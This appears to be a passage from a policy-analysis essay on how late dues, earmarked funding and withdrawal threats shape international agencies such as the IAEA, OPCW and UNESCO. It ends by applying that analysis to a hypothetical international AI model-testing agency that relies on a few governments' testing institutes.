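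*Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a Korea Times article by two former Australian officials, John Tilemann and John Carlson, describes the shortage at the IAEA. The United States and China together account for 45 percent of the annual budget and increasingly pay late. The article gives an ambiguous figure of roughly $250 million, which the newspaper's summary treats as the whole budget. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, so the $250 million must be what the two governments owe together.

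If only the United States pays late, the IAEA still has about three-quarters of its dues. When China also pays late, the agency has little more than half and must try to cover the rest from a reserve that was never meant to replace so much income. China usually pays the UN in instalments and may simply be doing the same with the IAEA.

Tilemann and Carlson think the two-year voting rule has been enough to prevent long defaults. They say uncertainty about late payments still forces the IAEA to reschedule or cancel planned work, but they do not name any inspection it has dropped.

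### What dues pay for, and what gifts pay for

Both agencies fund their routine inspections mainly from dues and much of their other work from voluntary money:

| | Mainly dues | Mainly voluntary money |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Routine safeguards inspections and headquarters staff | Technical cooperation, most nuclear security work, much of the extra monitoring in Iran |
| OPCW | Staff and inspections of chemical plants | Syria missions, some training, the new ChemTech Centre |

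Safeguards inspections take more than a third of the IAEA's regular budget. Members also pledge money each year, towards an agreed target, for technical cooperation, which helps poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and industry. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the IAEA created a voluntary nuclear security fund for protecting radioactive material from theft and terrorism.

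The division between mandatory and voluntary funding dates from the IAEA's Statute of 1956. It counts safeguards among the administrative expenses, which members must share according to a scale, and provides for voluntary contributions to other work. If inspections depended on voluntary contributions, donors could choose which countries the agency inspected, and the inspected countries would have reason to doubt the results. Technical aid benefits particular countries, and rich governments wanted to decide how much to give. Poorer members have long complained that this leaves the work they value most with the least certain funding.

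Around 1970, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly increased the number of reactors the IAEA had to inspect, and some poorer countries objected to paying, through the regular budget, for inspections of other countries' nuclear industries. Members kept the cost in the regular budget but reduced the poorer members' share. This compromise gave every member some responsibility for the inspections and prevented individual donors from deciding where to inspect.

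The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a different rule for the most expensive work. A state that owns chemical weapons must pay for their destruction and for the OPCW's checks on it, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. This worked for the United States and Russia, which paid for inspectors at their own destruction plants. Syria said in 2013 that it could not afford to pay, so the OPCW asked for voluntary contributions. The OPCW's work in Syria, its hardest inspection task, has depended largely on those contributions for more than a decade.

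Frozen budgets moved more inspection work onto voluntary money. According to the Congressional Research Service brief *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, the OPCW's dues follow a rule of zero nominal growth, so they don't rise with inflation. Tilemann and Carlson write that the large Western contributors imposed a similar policy on the IAEA, and that some of them then gave extra money for the programs they considered vital. New tasks therefore tend to start on voluntary money, even when they are central to the agency's purpose.

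The IAEA's monitoring in Iran shows the risk of relying on voluntary contributions. The agency used them to pay for extra checks under the interim nuclear deal of 2013, which cost about €800,000 a month. In August 2015, weeks after Iran and six powers had signed the full agreement, Director General Yukiya Amano told members that the money would run out by the end of September. Governments gave enough to continue, but the work was a high priority for the richest of them, and a similar task that no rich government cared about might have ended. The IAEA's ordinary inspections in Iran didn't depend on those appeals. Some continue at the Bushehr power plant, although the bombing of June 2025 forced inspectors to leave the country's other facilities.

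The split does not protect routine inspections when a large member fails to pay its dues on time, and the OPCW's pause shows that late dues can also stop voluntarily funded work.

### Whether the late payment was meant as pressure

In the two earlier cases, the United States clearly used its funding as pressure. It told the other members that restoring the money would require a guarantee for Israel in 1982 and Bustani's removal in 2002. No such demand to the OPCW or the IAEA appears in public accounts of the 2026 shortages, and the nine reforms that Washington set as conditions for paying its UN dues concern the UN itself.

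The American budget calendar explains part of the delay. Dues are owed in January, but since the early 1980s the United States has paid many agencies late in the year, after its own budget year begins on October 1. Other members also pay in instalments, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without paying the second half of its 2024 UN dues, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). An American debt in October is therefore normal, but one large enough to halt operations in late November is harder to explain this way.

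Cost doesn't explain the unpaid dues either. The €13.6 million that the United States apparently owed the OPCW is about 2 percent of the $725 million it paid the UN in September. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified the two inspection agencies as directly advancing US national security.

The most likely explanation is that the inspection agencies were caught in a wider hold on dues. The State Department pays the UN, the OPCW and the IAEA from the same budget account, so a hold intended for one can easily delay payments to the others. Officials who value inspections then have to argue for an exception. The shortage would then be a side effect, but the administration knew about it and could have ended it at little expense. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that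 the United States has "halted funding" for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Others think the delays are deliberate. Tilemann and Carlson say that the American and Chinese delays "amount to bullying behaviour" and could influence the IAEA's priorities. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Washington of deliberately obstructing the OPCW, according to Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026). His accusation is weak evidence of American motives, since the United States was threatening to attack Iran at the time. Neither he nor Tilemann and Carlson identify anything that Washington wanted in return.

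Unpaid dues keep inspectors at home whether a government withheld the money on purpose or forgot to send it, but the motive matters a great deal for how the shortage can end. In 1983 Blix could give the United States the assurance it wanted, and in 2002 a majority of those voting could dismiss Bustani. Dallafior faced no demand, so she could only cut spending and ask members to pay.

An unexplained delay in payment may still make an agency more cautious, because its staff have to guess what upset the payer and may avoid decisions that could upset it further. In her email to staff, Dallafior referred to the OPCW's "largest payer" without naming the United States, which may have been ordinary diplomatic courtesy. But if an agency also became more careful about whom it investigated, outsiders would find that very hard to detect, and the government that had paid late might never have asked for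 it.

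## When funding pressure and withdrawal threats succeed

The United States paid between a fifth and a quarter of the dues in nearly every dispute, but it sometimes got everything it asked for and sometimes got nothing. In the table, "share of the function" again refers to the agency's work, not its money, and a dash means the question did not arise.

| Case | Pressure | Demand | Share of budget | Share of the function | Replacement time | Concession | Cost to the state |
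|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 1974–76 | Congress barred dues | Fairer treatment of Israel | About a quarter | Small | – | Partial | Little |
| ILO, 1975–80 | Notice, then exit | Independent delegates, due process, less politics | 25% | Small | Never; gifts covered 16% | Little before the exit, more after it | Vote and board seat for over two years |
| IAEA, 1982–83 | Dues and participation suspended | Guarantee of Israel's rights | About a quarter | Not tested | – | Full, within months | Little |
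| UNESCO, 1983–2003 | Notice, then exit | Smaller budget, less politics, better management | 25% | Small | Never; UNESCO cut its work | Slight before the exit, more years later | Almost 19 years outside |
| OPCW, 2002 | Hints that dues would stop | Dismissal of the director-general | 22% | Not tested | – | Full, within months | A share of the compensation |
| UNESCO, 2011–23 | Laws stopped dues | No membership for Palestine | 22% | Small | Never in full | None | Vote, and a debt above $600 million |
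| UPU, 2018–19 | Notice | Right to set its own postal rates | Small | Largest packet market | No substitute | Nearly full, within a year | Higher charges on American mail |
| WHO, 2025–26 | Dues stopped, then exit | No terms stated | About 22% of dues | Leading laboratories for measles and flu | Years for equal laboratories | None visible | Vote, and some warning of outbreaks |
| UNESCO, 2025–26 | Notice | No terms it could meet | 22% of dues, 8% of income | Small | Not yet known | None | Vote, from 2027 |
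| UN, 2025–26 | Most dues withheld | Nine reforms | 22% | Mainly money | No reserve to cover the gap | Partial | Came close to losing its vote |
| UN human rights chief, 2026 | Warning about funding | No new term for him | 22%, mostly withheld already | Small | – | None | None visible |
| ILO, OPCW and IAEA, 2026 | Dues late or unpaid | None stated | A fifth to a quarter | Dues pay for routine inspections | Longer than the OPCW's reserve lasted | None | An ILO post, and inspections it wanted |
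| WHO, since the 1990s | Earmarked gifts from many donors | Work on chosen diseases | Over four-fifths of income in 2020–21 | Large for polio and malaria | Years for polio staff | Full on amounts, little on conclusions | Costs of negotiation and reporting |

Pressure succeeded most clearly at the IAEA, the OPCW and the UPU, where each case needed only one decision that could be taken at a single meeting. At the UPU, members gave way to a state that supplied little of the budget but much of the mail. Needing only one decision did not always lead to success, however. Members could also have refused the human rights chief a new term in one vote, but they gave it to him.

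### A condition for conceding

When a state threatens to leave unless an agency's members do what it wants, the members should concede if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the probability that the state leaves if they refuse, *L* is the loss they could not replace if it left, and *C* is the harm to them of conceding. *L* is roughly the yearly shortfall multiplied by the number of years it lasts.

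In the invented agency with fifty members, member A gives $136 million a year. If A left, other donors would at once give an extra $76 million a year, and the members would need two years to find the remaining $60 million a year, so *L* is $120 million. If A is as likely to leave as to stay after a refusal, refusing has an expected cost of $60 million. The other members should therefore accept the new fee that A wants for one service, which would cost them $20 million. They should refuse to give the largest payers a veto over the program if they put the cost of that veto at $200 million.

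| Demand (money in millions of dollars) | Chance A leaves if refused | Chance A leaves anyway | *L* | Expected saving from conceding | *C* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: new fee | 50% | 0% | 120 | 60 | 20 | Concede |
| Broad: veto | 50% | 0% | 120 | 60 | 200 | Refuse |
| Broad, exit certain | 100% | 0% | 120 | 120 | 200 | Refuse |
| Broad, four years to replace A | 90% | 0% | 240 | 216 | 200 | Concede |
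| Narrow, but A may leave anyway | 50% | 40% | 120 | 12 | 20 | Refuse |

A more believable threat doesn't win A the veto, because even a certain exit would harm the members less than the veto would. A longer replacement time does win it, even though A gives the same amount of money. In the last row, A might leave whatever the members do, so a concession is worth only the amount by which it lowers the risk of exit, here 10 percentage points. WHO in 2025 and UNESCO after 2011 were probably in this situation.

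A threat to withdraw is credible when leaving would cost the state less than staying on the present terms. If the present fee costs state A $50 million and leaving would cost it $40 million, A gains by leaving. If the fee costs A only $5 million, the other members won't expect it to leave over the fee and can safely refuse even a request that would cost them little. A narrow demand therefore works only if it also matters a great deal to the state making it and costs the others little, as the demand over the UPU's rates did.

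Withholding dues hurts a state less than leaving does, so other members are more likely to believe the threat. But they also expect the money to arrive eventually, which makes *L* smaller. If the state is already withholding most of what it owes, a further threat adds little pressure, as in the vote on the human rights chief.

The condition assumes that the members act as one careful negotiator, but they often don't. The governments that vote may not bear the consequences, as at UNESCO in 2011 and the OPCW in 2002. *C* also has no market price, and anyone who knows how a dispute ended can choose a value that fits. The condition is more useful for comparing designs in advance than for proving why a past threat worked.

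### Exits and threats in many countries

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They searched news reports and checked them against archives and other sources. They included only organizations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. The yearly number has not risen, although there are now far more organizations to leave. About half of the states that left came back.

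Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. The risk of exit when members refuse a state's demands is higher than one in ten, because some of the states that stayed did so after getting what they wanted. Suppose states make 100 threats and ten end in exit. If 30 states stayed because members conceded, members refused the other 70, and ten of those left, or one in seven. If 60 stayed because of concessions, ten of the 40 refused states left, or one in four. The risk of refusing therefore depends on how often concessions prevented an exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give no figure for that in the brief, and they call the conditions under which threats bring change "quite nuanced".

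They estimate on the politics site Good Authority that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, but that exit alone rarely produced deep change. This may be because, in their statistical results, states are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have moved away from other members' and when their power is declining. A state that wants something very different from the other members will usually make demands that are hard for them to accept. In the terms above, the states most willing to leave tend to face a high *C*.

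Some withdrawals involve no bargaining. Canada left the UN's tourism organization, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, and no reform of those bodies would have kept it in.

The International Whaling Commission found it easier to compromise over catch quotas than over a whaling ban. Several whaling states threatened to leave in 1959 over quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan took back their threats. The Netherlands left anyway but returned in 1962. The commission could adjust quotas gradually, much as the UPU's members could phase in new postal rates. In 1982 it agreed to stop commercial whaling altogether, which left the ban's supporters much less room to compromise. Canada left that year, and Japan left decades later after many failed attempts to negotiate.

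One state's exit seldom leads others to leave, except when that state is economically or politically powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. They may have been copying Britain or may have shared its complaint. Either way, members can underestimate *L* if they calculate it from one state's contribution alone.

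### Survival and the cost of leaving

Most agencies survive the loss of a member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tracked 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020, and found that withdrawals did not on average change the risk that an organization would close, even when a larger group of states left. Exits by founding members did raise the risk. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas were surprised to find that exits by economically powerful states were associated with a better chance of survival. Their case studies suggest that the remaining members reformed the organization or became more united, and that some powerful states returned.

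This does not show that an agency gains when its largest contributor leaves. Powerful states may tend to belong to larger and sturdier organizations, which are harder to close anyway. Earlier work by Debre and Dijkstra found that organizations with large secretariats were less likely to cease to exist because they coped better with outside pressure. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organizations, found that the institutional changes that followed threats and exits often strengthened the organization.

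Survival is a low standard, however. The survival studies count an organization as alive if it keeps at least three members and a secretariat and meets once in ten years. By that measure, WHO's loss of a quarter of its staff and the OPCW's suspended missions are not failures. *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions*, on the political science blog The Loop, similarly describes large bodies such as the UN as difficult to disband but adds that their survival is little evidence of whether they can solve the world's problems. The loss that matters in bargaining is usually the loss of some function, which the survival studies don't measure.

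Leaving also hurts the state, mostly by damaging its reputation. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawal was associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other governments became less likely to sign treaties with the state or elect it to a temporary seat on the Security Council. They found that material losses from leaving economic organizations were limited on average. One of several explanations they offer is that states tend to leave the organizations they can most easily do without.

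The United States has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so leaving smaller agencies can't make it lose an election to the Council. This probably makes its threats to leave them more credible than most governments' threats. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a clause that allows members to leave makes a weak state's threat more credible, which strengthens the state's position inside the organization.

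### What earmarking achieves and costs

The same comparison applies to earmarking. An agency that refuses a restricted gift loses all of it, while one that accepts it takes on only the extra administration and whatever distortion the restriction causes. This helps explain why agencies accept so many restricted gifts. Several studies have tried to measure these drawbacks.

*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compares earmarked and core-funded projects at the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It covers 7,571 projects approved from 1990 to 2020 and controls for differences between countries, sectors and years. It uses evaluators' ratings of how well each institution designed and supervised its projects, converted to a common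 scale from 1 to 6.

Earmarked World Bank projects scored on average only 0.06 points lower than core-funded ones, but they cost much more to supervise. Among roughly 3,100 projects with cost data, supervising an earmarked project cost about 1.5 times as much per year. The Bank seems to have spent the extra staff time partly to protect quality, since the loss in ratings was larger for budget-support loans, where it had less scope to do so.

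Donors may earmark money for political favorites that would have performed badly under any funding. To account for this, the researchers predicted earmarking from the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type approved in the same year, which should not reflect the merits of a particular project. The result held, but in separate tests of each institution, the effect was significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The effect on the World Bank's own performance also did not extend to ratings of what its projects achieved.

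Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, found a similar split at the level of whole organizations. They used 64 assessments of 32 development bodies by MOPAN, a network of donor governments, from 2009 to 2021. Organizations with a larger earmarked share scored worse on planning, management and monitoring, by more than a third of a standard deviation for each one-standard-deviation increase in earmarking. Earmarking had no clear effect on the results the organizations achieved. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), which depends heavily on earmarked money, scored near the bottom for management and near the top for results.

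Earmarking adds to the burden on staff. In 2016, WHO prepared 2,301 interim reports and 699 final reports for individual donors. A donor that cares mainly about results could still read both studies and keep earmarking, because more money can let an agency do more even if it runs less efficiently, and the donor doesn't bear the whole cost of the extra administration. Both studies also concern development work. A poorly timed inspection may do more harm than a poorly managed aid project, and neither study shows how earmarking would affect an inspector.

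The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* examines earmarked funding by 37 wealthy OECD countries from 1990 to 2020. Far-right governments gave international organizations about 30 percent less than other governments did. They gave less to UNHCR, which protects refugees, and more to the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which has the broader task of managing migration. When they did fund UNHCR, they were much more likely than other donors to pay for returning migrants to their home countries, which is not one of the agency's main aims.

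UN agencies would not accept every condition. Their mandates rule out projects that serve only certain nationalities or religions, so governments that wanted such terms turned to bilateral aid. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary gave hardly any earmarked money to international organizations and used its own aid program to combat migration. Donors therefore obtained the most where they could choose between two agencies that would both take the money. An agency risks more by refusing a donor's terms when the donor can easily take the money to another agency in the same field.

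### Why the record misleads

Publicly known cases probably make funding pressure and withdrawal threats look less effective than they are. If an ambassador privately tells a director-general that a program must end, and it does, a database built from news reports will miss the threat. States also tend to make public threats late. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) describes exit as brinkmanship that often follows the failure of ordinary methods such as voting and backroom deals. Public cases therefore overrepresent disputes in which other members had already refused the state's demands.

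Some institutions may make concessions without being threatened. Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied reforms at the World Bank from 1944 to 2018 and found that it usually rewarded the allies of its major stakeholders. When it was performing poorly, it made concessions to states outside that group to prevent unrest or departures. If they are right, officials respond to the risk of withdrawal before any government mentions leaving, and a list of threats would miss the resulting reforms.

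Reforms that were already coming make threats look more effective than they were. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave NATO over military spending, and other members sped up their increases. But they had agreed in 2014 to spend 2 percent of national income on defense, and Russia's seizure of Crimea that year had given them their own reason to spend more. The threat may have changed the speed but not the goal. The UPU's members had likewise planned to discuss rates in 2020. If members had already scheduled a change, it is better evidence that a threat affected timing than that it affected policy.

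American cases dominate accounts of UN funding because the United States pays the most, but they are a small part of the wider record of withdrawals. Before its 2026 announcements, the United States had left 18 formal international organizations, never more than two in one year. Those exits were about one in twenty of all withdrawals, or slightly more if its repeat exits count separately. The country's size, its permanent seat on the Security Council and a Congress separate from the executive all affect how its threats work, so findings from American cases may not apply to smaller contributors.

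In October 2015 UNESCO added Chinese documents about the Nanjing massacre to its Memory of the World register, a list of important historical records. Japan complained that it had no say in the process, and it withheld its 2016 dues until that December. In 2017 UNESCO's advisers postponed a decision on documents about "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into brothels. In 2021 members adopted rules that let a government hold up a nomination by objecting to it, until the governments concerned reach agreement.

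Japan owed only about a tenth of UNESCO's dues, but it was the largest actual payer because the United States was paying nothing. Its demand was also narrow, and governments worried about their own histories had reason to support it. Some of them might have wanted the new rules without Japan's pressure. Still, Japan, whose share was less than half the American one, got much of what it wanted while remaining a member, partly because the United States had already stopped paying.

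## An international AI agency that relies on two or three governments for testing

Japan's influence at UNESCO depended on who else paid dues. At an agency that tested AI models, a government's influence would depend more on who else could run the tests. No such agency exists. As of December 2026, the UN has a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, and the governments that test models cooperate through an informal network.

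### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and summarize existing research once a year. They don't cover military uses of AI or test models themselves. The Dialogue, which Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes as a discussion forum, brings governments, companies and researchers together for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, days after the panel released its *Preliminary Report*, and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

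Neither body received new money from the regular budget. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and lets governments, companies and foundations add voluntary contributions if they make them public. When a reporter reminded Guterres early in 2026 that the UN had no such resources, he answered that he expected to find the money and that members had an obligation to pay their dues (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

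The UN's technology office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union lend the UN Scientific Panel on AI its staff. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel named its donors but did not disclose how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. The panel's exposure to donor pressure is probably still small, because its experts work without pay and no donor supplies anything the others couldn't.

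### The network of testing institutes

In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British technology ministry's release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

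The network compares methods and writes guidance. The network's first guidance document, announced in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best.

Members had also held three joint exercises by July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The third concerned AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led one half of it, which tested whether agents leak private information or help with fraud. France and Kenya wrote extra tasks, and several members translated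 the tests and marked the results in their own languages.

The other half of the exercise covered cyberattacks. Only Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran those tests, while the other participating members analyzed the records. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* names nine participants, and the United States is not one of them. Even the three members that ran the tests ran into software faults, which affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks that the agents failed. They tested two open models, which anyone can download, so the exercise did not show which members could have tested an unreleased model.

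### Proposals for an agency

In 2024, a UN advisory body considered an agency with powers to monitor and verify, but recommended starting with a panel and a dialogue. More recent proposals differ mainly in who would do the checking.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went to the UN in September 2026 to propose a "single set of global principles and standards" and a leading role for the AI Security Institute. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that Trump called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme". Under Burnham's plan, one government would presumably supply and pay for much of the testing.

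Finlay (2026), who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wants to link the testing institutes with the UN panel so that more countries help decide what the institutes measure (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The institutes would presumably stay national and be funded by their own governments.

Model testing has a smaller role in two other proposals. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to focus on common rules and on helping poorer countries use AI. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement to limit the computing power used for training. A coalition led by the United States and China would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Such an agency would depend less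 on governments with testing institutes and more on those that host chip makers and data centers.

### Who can test what

Three members of the network have most of the known capacity, and each has a different strength:

| Institute | Yearly money | How it obtains unreleased models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Voluntary agreements with developers | Over 30 models by October 2025; GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 |
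| US center, renamed twice since 2025 | $10 million from Congress | Voluntary agreements with developers | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of models still unreleased |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | The AI Act lets the Commission demand access | Cyber tests of two open models in 2025 |
| Seven other members | Varies | Few public cases | Australia ran the same cyber tests; Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks |

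The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The count of 30 models comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament by the British AI minister. The American count comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center.

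IFP, a Washington think tank, counts part of a temporary loan and so puts the American budget at $15 million. It estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the $10 million from Congress would pay for at most 28 of them and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks the center needs $84 million a year to do what the administration has asked. To match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget, the United States would have to spend $850 million.

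Britain is adding to its lead. Its November 2026 budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million and put £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will give the wider biosecurity program up to £200 million in model credits and access, so two of the developers whose models Britain tests will also supply resources for its research.

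The tests also show the gap in capacity. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such a comparison requires repeatedly testing the strongest closed models over a long period. The American center has an advantage that money doesn't buy, because developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test them in classified facilities.

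#### The models Britain did not receive

Britain has the largest budget but no major developer of its own. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and no organization outside the United States had the model.

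Later that month Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that American officials had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The officials said they wanted to secure American systems first. The request evidently did not cover every model, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

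The US government relented within weeks. On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country in Britain's position has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

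The American government can also remove a model that is already on the market. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount.

### An agency with three suppliers

Take the invented agency with fifty members again, and suppose that it now tests AI models. Member A still pays 22 percent of the dues, B pays 20 percent and C pays 8 percent, and the other 47 members share the remaining half equally. The agency has no laboratory. A, B and C run 100 tests a year for it at their own expense:

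| Kind of test | A | B | C | Total | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 2.6 |
| Strength of safeguards | 10 | 15 | 15 | 40 | 2.9 |
| All tests | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 2.6 |

The effective number of suppliers is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would leave the agency just as dependent. It equals one divided by the sum of the suppliers' squared shares. For all tests, the squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the effective number is about 2.6. For cyber tests, A's share is 1, so the effective number is one.

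The same calculation for dues gives about ten. Dues come from a broad base of members, and the largest payer's share is capped at 22 percent. But the cap applies only to money, and A runs half of the tests and all of the cyber tests. Putting a price on the tests would still understate the agency's reliance on A. At $400,000 each, the 100 tests are worth $40 million, and A's dues and tests together would come to $42 million out of $140 million, or 30 percent.

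These figures understate A's position because they count the governments that run tests but not those that control the models. Suppose that 80 of the 100 tests concern unreleased models from companies in A, and the other 20 concern open models. If B's and C's tests have the same mix, 40 of their 50 require a model from A. If A left and stopped its companies from sharing models, the agency would lose those 40 tests and A's own 50, leaving ten. Under these assumptions, A would control 90 percent of the agency's testing while paying 22 percent of its dues.

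### Choosing which risks to test

A, B and C could shape the agency's program without making threats. Suppose the members vote to add 20 tests of how AI agents behave when unsupervised. If all three governments decline to run them, the agency can't carry out the decision. WHO has a similar problem with chronic disease, but it can spend some of its dues on work that donors neglect. The AI agency could also use dues to pay for the tests, but it would still need testers with the right skills and a developer willing to share the model.

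Governments already decide which risks their institutes study, and they have changed their minds quickly. In February 2025, Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

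The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and accused earlier officials of using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

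The 2025 change altered the center's work as well as its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the center's current tasks, which include assessing foreign models for hidden weaknesses and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An agency that borrowed the center's testers would therefore depend on people whose job includes opposing some rules that other members might want.

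Its management is unsettled too. The center lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days of his appointment, and had no permanent head in November. It has stopped publishing its research, and its staff have begun reporting informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the center more influence and money. Even if it did, other governments couldn't count on the center to run the same tests from one year to the next.

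### Slowing the tests

At the OPCW in 2026, unpaid dues stopped inspections once the agency had used up its reserve. The AI agency would have no reserve of tests, because models can't be tested before they exist.

Suppose developers give the agency six weeks with each new model before release, and A normally needs four weeks for its cyber tests. If A takes eight weeks, the results arrive too late to affect the release. By the end of the year A will still have delivered its 50 tests, and the agency will have no arrears to record and no rule under which A loses its vote. Late dues can still pay for later work, but a test is much less useful after the model's release. Six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Britain's announcement that it had regained access to new models.

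The Mythos episode also resembles the OPCW's shortage in that the US government does not seem to have wanted anything from Britain in return. Its stated reason, that it needed to secure American systems first, is plausible. A testing agency would find it even harder than the OPCW to tell pressure from ordinary caution, because governments often have good reasons to be careful with a powerful model.

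### Giving notice before a finding

A could give notice that it will leave in a year just as the agency is about to publish a finding that a model from one of A's companies can carry out serious cyberattacks. The closest case is the American notice to the Universal Postal Union, which was also more forceful because of its timing. But postal rates could rise in yearly stages, while the agency could only publish its finding or postpone it.

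The condition for conceding shows why the notice might work. Suppose the members think each month without cyber tests would do $10 million of harm and publishing the finding two months late would do $20 million. They see a 20 percent chance that A leaves if they refuse to wait, and they believe A will stay if they agree. If replacing A's cyber testers would take 18 months, *L* is $180 million and refusing has an expected cost of $36 million, so the members should postpone publication. If it would take six months, *L* is $60 million and the expected cost falls to $12 million, so they should publish on time.

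Delay also matters more for AI than it did for post. Changing postal rates two months late would have made little difference, but in two months a company could release the model, sell it around the world and start work on its successor.

### Leaving the agency

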